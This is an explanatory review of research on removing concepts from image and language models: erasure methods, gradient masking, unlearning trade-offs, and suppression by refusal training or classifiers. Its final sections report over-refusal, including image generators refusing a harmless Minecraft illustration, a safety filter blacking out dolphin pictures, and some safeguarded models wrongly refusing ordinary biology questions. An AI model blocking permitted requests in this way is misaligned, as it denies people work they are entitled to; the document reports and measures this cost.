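For each prompt, they record the activity of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network, halfway through generation, and average it over the whole picture. This gives one point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all prompts that produce a horse form the horse's activation region. The overlap coefficient is

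κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts also occupy ÷ total volume of the target's region

Wang and colleagues first widen every region by a small margin, ρ. A κ of 0 means the target shares no space with other concepts, and a κ of 1 means other concepts cover its region completely.

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept. They measure the share of the target's points that have a neighbour's point nearby, meaning no farther away than the median distance between two of the target's own points. About 78% of the horse points are near a mare point. Adding ponies raises the share to 81%, and adding five more neighbours doesn't raise it further. Castle has six neighbours, including fortress and palace, but together they cover only 27% of its points.

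The estimate of κ depends heavily on the stage of generation and the layer. Castle's κ falls from 0.77 early in generation to 0.27 halfway through and 0.20 near the end, and across six layers it ranges from 0 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking of concepts, which is more stable.

### The bound, with an example

Their main theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) ÷ L

- **ε** is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Perfect erasure means ε = 0.
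- **γ** is the developer's limit on how far, on average, the edit may move the activations for prompts about other concepts. Perfect preservation means γ = 0.
- **L** is the most that the chance of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit.

Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 by comparing prompts on the unedited model. Suppose a developer wants no prompt to produce a horse more than 5% of the time. κ is 0.81 for horses, so γ must be at least 0.81 × 0.95 ÷ 0.174, or about 4.4 units. For castles, κ is 0.27 and the minimum is about 1.5. If the developer accepts horses up to half the time, the minimum for horses falls to about 2.3.

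When a fine-tuning method called TRUST erased the concept of horses, it moved the activations for horse prompts by an average of 15.8 units. It moved activations by 8.8 for prompts about related concepts such as pony and donkey, and by 3.1 for unrelated prompts about castles and cars.

### The proof and its weak step

The proof has three steps:

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the horse's region produces a horse. Afterwards, it does so with a chance of at most ε. The chance has therefore fallen by at least 1 − ε.
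2. Moving the activations by one unit changes that chance by at most L. The edit must therefore have moved the activations for this prompt by at least (1 − ε) ÷ L.
3. Other concepts occupy a share κ of the horse's region. If at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in this overlap, and the edit moves them just as far, the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε) ÷ L.

The third step is the problem because κ is the share of the horse's region that other concepts also occupy, while the bound depends on the share of prompts about those other concepts that fall in the overlap. Suppose the horse's region has a volume of 10, and other concepts occupy 8 of it plus 92 elsewhere, so κ is 0.8. If prompts about the other concepts are spread evenly over their total volume of 100, only 8% of them fall in the overlap, and the guaranteed movement is a tenth of what the theorem states.

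In an appendix, Wang and colleagues bridge this gap by assuming "mass-volume regularity", meaning that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. They write that this holds when prompts are spread roughly evenly within each concept's region, but it fails in the example above, where the prompts are spread perfectly evenly. An even spread is enough only if all the other concepts together take up no more space than the target.

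Wang and colleagues list 65 concepts, and horse has seven neighbours among the other 64. They report negligible overlap with concepts outside the neighbourhood, and their definition of γ weights every other concept equally. At most 7 in 64 prompts, or about 11%, could then fall in the overlap, so under the argument the guaranteed movement for horse would be at most 0.6 units, not 4.4. Averaging over neighbours alone would give a higher figure, but that requires measuring the overlap instead as the share of donkey or pony points that lie near a horse point.

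Perfect erasure must still move the activations of any prompts about other concepts that fall within the target's own region, though this is a weaker conclusion. The proof also covers prompts in the margin around that region, but for those the smoothness assumption guarantees only that activations move by at least (1 − ε) ÷ L − ρ.

Moving the activations also doesn't necessarily make the pictures worse, because L limits how much harm a given movement can do but sets no minimum. An edit could move the activations for donkey prompts in a direction that doesn't affect how well the model draws donkeys. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model must lose any particular share of its donkey pictures.

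One of Wang and colleagues' own results also casts doubt on the link between activations and pictures. SEOT did not measurably move the target's activations at a later layer, although it removed the target from 83% of the pictures whose prompts named it. If an edit can change a picture without moving the activations at the measured layer, the bound doesn't hold for that layer. At the middle layer, Wang and colleagues checked six fine-tuning methods, and each noticeably moved the target's activations.

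### Thirteen methods compared

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Wang and colleagues used 13 methods to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then prompted each edited model for the target, its neighbours and unrelated concepts such as cactuses. An automatic classifier assigned each image one of 65 labels.

The table shows results for eight of the methods, averaged over the five targets. The second column gives the share of direct requests that no longer produced the target. The last two give accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. STEREO's erasure figure is the average of its five separate results.

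| Method | Target erased | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (closed form) | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| RECE (closed form) | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| TRUST (fine-tuning) | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE (fine-tuning) | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn (fine-tuning) | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO (fine-tuning) | 98.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| SEOT (during generation) | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
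| SLD (during generation) | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |

None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbouring concepts. The theorem doesn't predict those thresholds, and TRUST nearly met both. Most methods hardly affected unrelated concepts, so their damage was clearly local.

Testing with direct requests also makes erasure look more thorough than it is. Wang and colleagues wrote indirect prompts that used words such as "jockey" and "racetrack" but didn't mention a horse. The original model drew a horse for 75.5% of them. It still did so for 33.5% after erasure with ESD and for 7.5% after erasure with STEREO.

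The next table shows how well three methods preserved neighbours for each target, in order of κ.

| Target | κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 83.1 | 98.2 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 82.0 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 71.4 | 97.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 64.1 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 63.1 | 84.2 |

For STEREO and AdvUnlearn, the damage rises with κ in exactly the predicted order, but for SEOT it doesn't. The choice of method matters more than κ. STEREO and SEOT both removed at least 98% of castles. SEOT preserved 98% of the model's accuracy on similar buildings and STEREO preserved 32%, so most of STEREO's damage there was avoidable.

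Castle is the only one of these targets with a low κ, so Wang and colleagues tested four methods on five more: snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car. As κ rose from 0.37 for snake to 0.83 for car, average neighbour preservation fell steadily, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. Preservation varied far more between methods, from 16% to 27% for STEREO to 74% to 82% for ESD. The effect of κ is hard to isolate because the methods also erased some targets much more thoroughly than others. ESD, for example, removed 98% of snakes but only 40% of trees.

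On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only individual results that passed both thresholds were for castle with either SEOT or AdvUnlearn, and for snake with ESD. Both targets have a low κ. Wang and colleagues propose measuring κ before an erasure to predict which targets a developer can remove cleanly. This seems reasonable as a rough guide.

They also tested the theorem directly by measuring how far activations moved. STEREO moved the neighbours' activations by 76 units for castle and 257 for dog, nearly in proportion to κ. However, this near-proportionality depends on combining two layers, because they measured κ at the middle layer and the movement at a later one. At that later layer, κ is similar for castle (0.39) and cat (0.36), but the movement was three times as large for cat (234 units).

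Dogs and castles differ in many ways besides κ, so none of these comparisons shows that overlap causes the damage. Showing that would require models that differ only in how entangled a concept is. Wybitul and colleagues trained language models of this kind.

### Newer image models

On SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD. Neighbour preservation again fell as κ rose:

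| Target | κ on SDXL | Target erased | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 |

Three concepts are too few to establish a trend, but the results for cat and castle both pass the two thresholds that no method passed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for any target with a κ of 0.52 or more. Absolute κ values may not be comparable between models. Even so, heavy overlap with other concepts evidently doesn't always rule out a good compromise.

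FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture, fared much worse. ESD removed 78% to 85% of the targets but preserved only 36% to 41% of the model's accuracy on neighbours, although unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. Wang and colleagues couldn't test the role of κ in this damage because FLUX has no comparable cross-attention layer, and their substitute measure came out near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots.

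All the targets were everyday objects and animals. Wang and colleagues did not test nudity, violence, artistic styles or real people.

### Why the bound does not apply directly to filtering

The theorem concerns a model that already represents the target and its neighbours in overlapping regions, but a model trained from scratch on filtered data has no target region for an edit to move.

A large distance between the activations of a filtered model and those of an unfiltered twin wouldn't imply any loss, because two separately trained networks can draw equally good donkeys with very different internal activity. The bound also has no term for losses caused by missing training pictures. Wang and colleagues trained no filtered models, so it is unknown whether a high κ predicts which neighbours a filter would harm.

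### How far the damage spreads

Other studies of erasure also found that it mainly harms closely related concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased one at a time and generated 500 pictures of each concept. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, clearly reduced the model's ability to draw the other four breeds and left most of the remaining concepts unchanged. Erasing concept A could harm concept B more than erasing B harmed A.

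Bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes were exceptions, getting worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model drew them recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. An ability that a model has barely learned may be easy to disturb, even if it is unrelated to the target. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the exceptions were bell cotes and projectors.

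The choice of replacement concept also affects how much other concepts are damaged. Redirecting "English springer" to another spaniel preserved them better than redirecting it to an empty prompt. Redirecting it to a synonym did even less harm but largely failed to erase the breed.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five erasure methods on EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested concept. After cats are erased, for example, "similar objects" might be tigers. For artists, the researchers erased one painter and requested others with a similar style. Paired concepts are ones people often name together, such as the sun and the moon.

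| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, UCE did little damage to neighbouring concepts but left much of the target intact. Among the other four methods, stronger erasure of objects did almost no extra damage to similar objects, which stayed at 64% to 66%. The losses for paired concepts suggest that erasure can also damage concepts that don't look like the target. Erasing the sun can make a model worse at drawing the moon, perhaps because captions often mention both.

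In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used four methods to erase "cup" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also damaged its ability to draw wine glasses, a harmless related concept. The share of pictures with a recognisable cup fell from 92% to between 8% and 10%, and the share with a recognisable wine glass fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Of the four methods, UCE preserved wine glasses best.

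Saha and colleagues also found damage much farther from the target. Accuracy on all the concepts that their six methods should have preserved, including unrelated ones, fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. This conflicts with the near-perfect scores for unrelated concepts in Wang and colleagues' tests. The results may differ because most of Saha and colleagues' prompts describe an object's size, colour or material, as in "small red wooden car", and erasure seems to disrupt such descriptions. When a prompt named both the target object and another one, the target's attribute appeared on the other object in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards. A test that uses only plain nouns would not detect this kind of damage.

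### Erasing nudity and drawing people

Bui and colleagues also erased nudity, and this barely affected most of the 25 concepts they tested. But all 25 were dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings or equipment, so the test didn't include the concepts closest to nudity, people and their bodies.

Kim and colleagues found much more serious effects when they prompted models to draw people. After one of three methods (AdvUnlearn, AGE or STEREO) had erased nudity from a model, it often drew no person when given the prompt "A person". Human evaluators' counts of the pictures that contained a person confirmed that existing methods often remove people along with nudity.

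To measure this automatically, Kim and colleagues use the share of pictures that CLIP matches more closely to "person" than to any of 80 everyday objects. Across several targets and methods, this score correlated strongly with the human counts (0.905). The main exception was STEREO. Its models still drew figures, but these were barely recognisable, so a count of people would understate the damage.

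Chen and colleagues looked at body parts. They gave prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures to 13 erased models and used a detector called NudeNet to find exposed skin. For each model, they compared the reduction in breasts, buttocks and genitals with the reduction in feet, armpits and bellies:

difference = % reduction in sexual body parts − % reduction in other body parts

A high score means that the method mainly removed the sexual body parts. The mildest setting of SLD scored best, at 12.0 points, and its strongest setting scored 3.8. The fine-tuning method SalUn scored −6.4, so it removed feet and bellies more than the sexual parts. Chen and colleagues think that SalUn, which learns from unsafe pictures, came to associate the whole body with nudity. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the ability to draw the other parts, because a model that puts clothes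 on everyone also shows fewer bellies and armpits, even if it could still draw them for a prompt about swimmers.

The same study shows that stronger erasure can lower general picture quality, though the trade-off varies by method. Chen and colleagues erased nudity, violence and horror together, then generated pictures from 10,000 ordinary captions. Moving SLD from its mildest to its strongest setting raised the reduction in unsafe pictures from 58% to 92% but worsened FID from 24.0 to 33.4. MACE did worse on both measures, with a 34% reduction and an FID of 51.2. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports a smaller trade-off for nudity alone. A detector found 1,234 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 224 with the weaker version of the paper's method and 180 with the stronger one. FID worsened from 27.3 to 29.6 between the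 two versions.

Counts of exposed body parts are unreliable. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a standard nudity detector on pictures chosen for their easily recognisable nudity. The detector found at least one exposed part in only 68% to 73% of them, and it also flagged some parts wrongly.

None of these scores measures whether a clothed person has plausible limbs or the right number of fingers. Kim and colleagues' erasure method protects harmless words that describe pictures of the target concept, and in their tests it preserved people much better than existing methods did. But it leaves "body" unprotected because the word is too close to nudity. The method may therefore bring people back without much improving their anatomy, and these scores would not show the problem.

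## Language models in which entanglement is varied on purpose

Wybitul and colleagues tested whether entanglement causes collateral damage by varying how entangled the same target, biology, was in different language models. Entanglement here means shared features inside the model, not shared training texts. The researchers controlled it with selective gradient masking, a training method that others had developed as an alternative to filtering.

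### How selective gradient masking works

Each time a model trains on a piece of text, it computes a gradient, which gives the change to every weight that would reduce its error on that text. Ordinarily any text can change any weight, so knowledge of a subject can end up scattered across the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed controlling which parts of the network each text can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. It has five steps:

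1. In every layer, reserve a few parts for biology. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each word separately.
2. When the model trains on a biology article, let it use all its weights to make predictions, but set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved parts. Only the reserved parts learn from the article.
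3. On a random tenth of the other articles, switch the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the model learns to do without them.
4. On the remaining articles, train as usual.
5. After training, delete the reserved parts by setting their weights to zero.

The original version of gradient routing blocks the error signal as it passes back through the network, which also disturbs the weights that are supposed to be trained. On the same Wikipedia data, a model trained this way finished with roughly the losses that a filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

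### Masking against two filters

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on filtered data spent more of their training on the remaining articles.

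The researchers converted each model's loss into a compute penalty:

penalty = 1 − (computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss ÷ computing power used)

A penalty of 38% means an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 62% of the computing power. A negative penalty means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology (target) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (neighbours) | Culture, geography and history (control) |
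|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The weak filter gives an unusually direct measurement of collateral loss. It kept the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and the filtered model trained on slightly more of them than the unfiltered model did. The filtered model was still worse at those subjects, though it was better at history and culture. The unfiltered model must therefore have learned something useful about the neighbouring subjects from the biology articles. Some misfiled articles may have contributed to the loss, since each article could have only one label.

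Masking did much more damage to neighbouring subjects than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking still offers a better trade-off, because at any given loss on those subjects, the masked model is worse at biology than the weakly filtered one. But the weakly filtered model matches the masked model's loss on those subjects only partway through training, and a developer would normally finish the training. Masking raised the biology penalty from 95% to 99%. That increase clearly isn't worth the extra damage when the subject being removed is harmless, but it might be when the subject is weapons research.

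Masking has a clearer advantage over the strict filter, because it removed more biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects. A developer who distrusts the labels on medical articles can leave those articles in and rely on the reserved parts to pick up some of the biology. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military history as the target. They report only an average for the neighbouring subjects, so the damage to medicine and chemistry may have differed.

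The reserved parts also learn biology poorly. The masked model had a biology penalty of 85% before deletion, so a company that kept an undeleted copy for trusted biologists would be giving them a model that is poor at biology. A looser version, with more reserved units and fewer blocked updates, had penalties of 30% on biology and 3% on neighbouring subjects before deletion. Its biology penalty rose to 88% after deletion.

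### Mislabelled text

If a filter misses a biology article, the model can learn from it. With masking, the reserved parts can absorb much of what the model learns from such an article. Once these parts have specialised in biology, they respond most strongly to biology text, so ordinary training on an unlabelled biology article mainly changes them. Shilov and colleagues measured the size of the updates and found this pattern, although the other weights also changed somewhat.

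To test this with known errors, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled and calculated

leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

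Masking still reduced English performance. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model was about as good at English at the end of training as a filtered model was 80% of the way through. The loss was largest when the labels were accurate, which is also when a filter works best.

GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to knowledge, applies the same idea to larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only half of the data had labels, an 800-million-parameter model with its modules removed predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computing power. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 85%, so filtering removed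 much less of the capability. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally well.

GRAM's score on ordinary text also stayed close to filtering's in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues average this score over web pages, general research papers and code, so a drop in performance on ordinary biology after virology is removed could easily go unnoticed.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies masking to models that have already learned the dangerous material. These models contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and only some of them process each token. The researchers freeze the shared parts of the model. They use the dangerous text to update only a few removable experts, and train the other experts on general text with the removable ones left out.

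### Six models with the same training data

Wybitul and colleagues used masking to control entanglement and kept the reserved parts. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia articles, with the same design and size as the 254-million-parameter model above. One had ordinary training throughout, and the others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. Spreading the masked steps evenly through training would have controlled entanglement less well, because even a few of them can start the absorption process and separate biology strongly.

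An earlier study, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), used one model and varied how much its internal representations of the target and retained examples overlapped. Every unlearning method tested did worse as overlap increased from low to medium to high. But different examples can be harder to unlearn for other reasons, so this was only indirect evidence that overlap was the cause.

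To check that masking had separated biology from the rest, Wybitul and colleagues took each model's last-layer activity for a sample of articles and compared the clouds of points in three ways:

- **The variance entanglement score** compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy** transforms the points so that differences in the clouds' shapes also count, then measures the distance between their averages.
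- **Sliced Wasserstein distance** measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

All three showed biology moving away from other subjects as the share of masked training increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. Biology separated from medicine, chemistry and the environment only about two-thirds as much as from more distant subjects. These neighbouring subjects also moved slightly away from the distant ones, even though the training had treated both groups alike. The researchers suspect that unlabelled biology inside medical and chemical articles caused this shift.

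### Three ways to unlearn biology

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model. None of the methods involved training on articles about the neighbouring subjects, so nothing directly protected the model's knowledge of those subjects.

**Weighted gradient ascent** trains the model to get worse at biology and stay good at other subjects. It minimises

loss on other text − λ × weighted loss on biology

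where λ sets the strength of the unlearning. The weight for each biology token is the probability that the model gives it, raised to the power 0.1. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.5. The method therefore concentrates on what the model knows best.

**Weight divergence regularization** uses no biology text. It trains on other subjects while pushing the weights away from their original values:

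loss on other text − λ × distance from the original weights

Training on the other subjects keeps that knowledge in place, while biology has no such protection.

**RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the internal activity in one layer towards random directions when the model processes biology, and keeps it close to its original values when the model processes other text. Wybitul and colleagues applied it to layer 7 and let it change weights in layers 5 to 7.

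Comparing damage is fair only if the models have forgotten the same amount, so the researchers compared them at the point where biology loss had risen by 0.4. At that point, the probability a model assigns to the correct biology token has fallen by about a third on average. The table gives the damage to the model with no masking as a multiple of the damage to the most separated models.

| Method | Damage to distant subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
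|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times, with overlapping error ranges | Same order of models, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

With gradient ascent, the models fell into the same two groups as in the separation measurements. Models with at least 60% masked training did well, and those with 40% or less did badly. RMU gave one odd result for distant subjects, where the model with only 20% masked training did about as well as the most separated ones despite its high measured entanglement.

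RMU did so little damage that the order for neighbouring subjects may have been undetectable. Its effect on distant subjects was about a hundredth that of weight divergence regularization. As with image models, the choice of method can matter far more than how entangled the target is.

### What else masking changed

The experiment is much better evidence than a comparison of different concepts, because all six models had the same training articles and unlearning methods. Something about masked training clearly made unlearning less damaging. Wybitul and colleagues conclude that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage, but they point out that their training may have changed other properties of the models.

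One of those properties is where the model stores its knowledge. Masking concentrates biology in a small set of weights, which could make it easier to remove even if the activity in the last layer stayed just as entangled. Masking also trains the rest of the model with the reserved parts switched off, so the model may be less affected when unlearning disrupts those parts.

The models had also learned different amounts of biology before deletion. Shilov and colleagues' 85% penalty at that stage suggests that the fully masked model may have learned much less than the ordinary one. Raising its loss by 0.4 may be a different task from doing so in a model that has learned the subject well, even though Wybitul and colleagues measured every change from the model's own starting point.

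A useful control would be to mask a different subject, such as military history, and then unlearn biology. If this also made unlearning biology less damaging, the benefit would come from masked training in general rather than from separating biology. Training several models at each level of masking would also help, because the researchers repeated the unlearning with five random seeds but trained only one model per level.

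### Damage falls mostly on the nearest knowledge

Wybitul and colleagues studied one target in six models. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) studied 100 targets in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects, drew ten sets of 50 passages from each subject, and unlearned each set with three methods. They then measured perplexity on the target passages, other passages on the same subject, and passages on the other nine subjects.

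Damage decreased with distance for every combination of model and method. The table shows results for Llama with plain gradient ascent, which does nothing to protect other knowledge. The quiz results come from a follow-up test with multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity after ÷ before | Fall in quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 5.20 | 9.3 points |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 3.6 points |
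| Other subjects | 2.42 | 2.9 points |

The local damage looks small on the quiz, where accuracy on the same subject fell only 0.7 points more than accuracy on unrelated subjects. Most of the same-subject loss was therefore general damage from a crude method. The other two methods were much gentler, raising perplexity on the target itself by no more than 65%.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. For each pair of target and test passages, they predicted

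damage ratio = log(perplexity increase on the test passages) ÷ log(perplexity increase on the target)

where each increase is perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before. A ratio of 0 means no damage to the test passages, and 1 means as much damage as to the target. Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects. Their predictor used features of the texts, such as length, vocabulary and position in a map of meanings made by a separate small model. The distance between the two sets of passages on that map was the most useful feature.

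On subjects left out of the predictor's training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage reached 0.93 for gradient ascent and was at least 0.51 for the method that was hardest to predict. But another comparison in the paper, on Llama alone, found correlations of only 0.54 to 0.59 in the same kind of test. The predictor may therefore help decide which neighbours to check first, but they still need to be checked. Wybitul and colleagues also found large differences between models trained on identical text, so text features can't capture everything that matters.

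Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned image classifiers with one retrained without the deleted pictures, to distinguish damage done by unlearning from losses due to missing data. They deleted half of the training pictures of couches. The retrained classifier recognised 72.1% of all test pictures and 49.6% of couches. A classifier altered by a method called influence unlearning recognised 71.5% of all test pictures but only 32.0% of couches. The missing pictures can't explain the 17.6-point gap on couches, since the retrained classifier lacked them too.

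Dolgova and Stich also proved a result for a much simpler case, linear regression with one deleted example. Using gradient ascent to unlearn that example causes an excess error on another example of approximately

excess error = c × (overlap between the two examples' features)²

where c is the same for every other example. Doubling the overlap therefore quadruples the damage. Real networks are more complicated, but in the couch experiment, too, the pictures most similar to the deleted ones usually suffered most.

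The proposed remedy trains a small classifier on the remaining pictures most similar to the deleted ones, then relabels the deleted pictures with its guesses. This raised accuracy on test couches to 43.0%, 6.6 points below the retrained classifier. Assigning random labels kept accuracy on test couches at 50.2% but lowered overall accuracy to 67.9%.

Another remedy is to train more often on the vulnerable knowledge during unlearning. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found that when a language model unlearned a set of facts, its score fell most on the retained questions closest to those facts. When they trained more often on these questions, the score on neighbouring facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The original model scored 87.6, so the extra training recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Cheng and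 colleagues first remove the target while protecting distant knowledge, then repair the neighbouring knowledge.

### Protecting harmless uses of dangerous knowledge

The closest neighbour of a dangerous concept may be a harmless use of the same concept. *ConceptGuard* (2026) therefore pairs harmful and benign questions about subjects such as computer security and biochemistry. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used 2,076 of the benign questions to mark out the activity that unlearning should leave alone. The method finds the directions that account for 95% of this activity and allows only changes that have no effect along them:

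permitted change = ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

Here ΔW is the change that unlearning would otherwise make to a layer's weights, the columns of V are the protected directions, and I is the identity matrix. In the layers Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. The results are less encouraging than that figure, which seems to leave plenty of room for removing dangerous knowledge. The table gives scores before and after the fine-tuning version of the method. Random guessing would score 25% on both knowledge tests.

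| Model | Dangerous computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) | Benign questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 100 → 100 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 99.6 → 99.8 |

Only Granite lost much dangerous knowledge, and it lost about three-quarters of its margin over chance on both tests. Scores on benign questions were perfect or near-perfect, but Ronchetti counted whether the model answered, not whether the answer was right, so Granite could have become useless to a security engineer without its score falling.

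The method changed Qwen's behaviour more than its knowledge. Qwen complied with 1.5% of direct harmful requests, down from 17.9%, but retained nearly all its knowledge of dangerous computer security. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly teaches such models to refuse.

### Would separation make filtering less costly?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested whether a filter does less collateral damage when the target concept and its neighbours are better separated inside a model. Wybitul and colleagues used a filtered model only to decide when to stop unlearning. Their design also doesn't carry over to filtering, because removing the biology articles leaves hardly any biology to send to the reserved parts of the model.

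Separating the concepts would probably help less with filtering than with unlearning, because separation can't replace what the filtered text would have taught. If biology articles help a model understand medicine, keeping the two subjects apart might even reduce that help in a model trained on unfiltered data.

The masked model's 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because deleting the reserved parts may also have removed medical knowledge they had absorbed from unlabelled articles.

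A workable test would measure how strongly each of several dozen subjects overlaps with its neighbours in one unfiltered model. Researchers would then filter out one subject at a time, retrain the model, and see whether the neighbours with the most overlap lost the most capability. They would have to account for the number of training articles each pair of subjects shares, since removing those articles would cause losses regardless of how the model represented the subjects. Su and colleagues' text distances would be worth including because a developer can calculate them before training any model.

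## Filtering, unlearning and suppression at use compared

Suppression at use leaves an ability in the model, so it shouldn't weaken the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The cost falls instead on people whose harmless requests the system blocks by mistake, which researchers call over-refusal. The natural measure is a false-block rate, not a drop in a test score:

false-block rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ harmless requests made

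### How suppression works

In refusal training, a developer trains an already trained model further on example requests, pairing harmful ones with refusals and the rest with ordinary answers. The model then has to generalize to requests that were not among the examples. A classifier instead screens the request before the main model answers, or the answer before the user sees it, and the developer can adjust the classifier without changing the main model.

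Both kinds of safeguard can react to alarming words instead of meaning. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a request to illustrate a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. Two image generators refused the request, and two others produced the illustration.

An image safety checker is a classifier for finished pictures. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, describes an early one from 2022. It used CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, to turn each new picture into a list of numbers. It then compared that list with 17 fixed lists, each standing for an unwanted concept, and blocked the picture if for any concept

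similarity − threshold + adjustment > 0

The user then got a black square, as Boykis did after asking for dolphins. The adjustment was normally zero, and according to a comment in the code, raising it would block more harmless pictures. The developers had published the concepts only as numbers, so a user couldn't tell which concept the dolphins had resembled. Researchers later worked out that the concepts were sexual terms.

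### False blocks in biology

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 language models on 542 questions written by biologists, asking each model every question ten times. The models should answer 144 of these questions, which cover ordinary biology and harmless aspects of risky subjects. Most models answered more than 98% of them. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models, whose wrong refusals were concentrated in the subjects closest to dangerous material.

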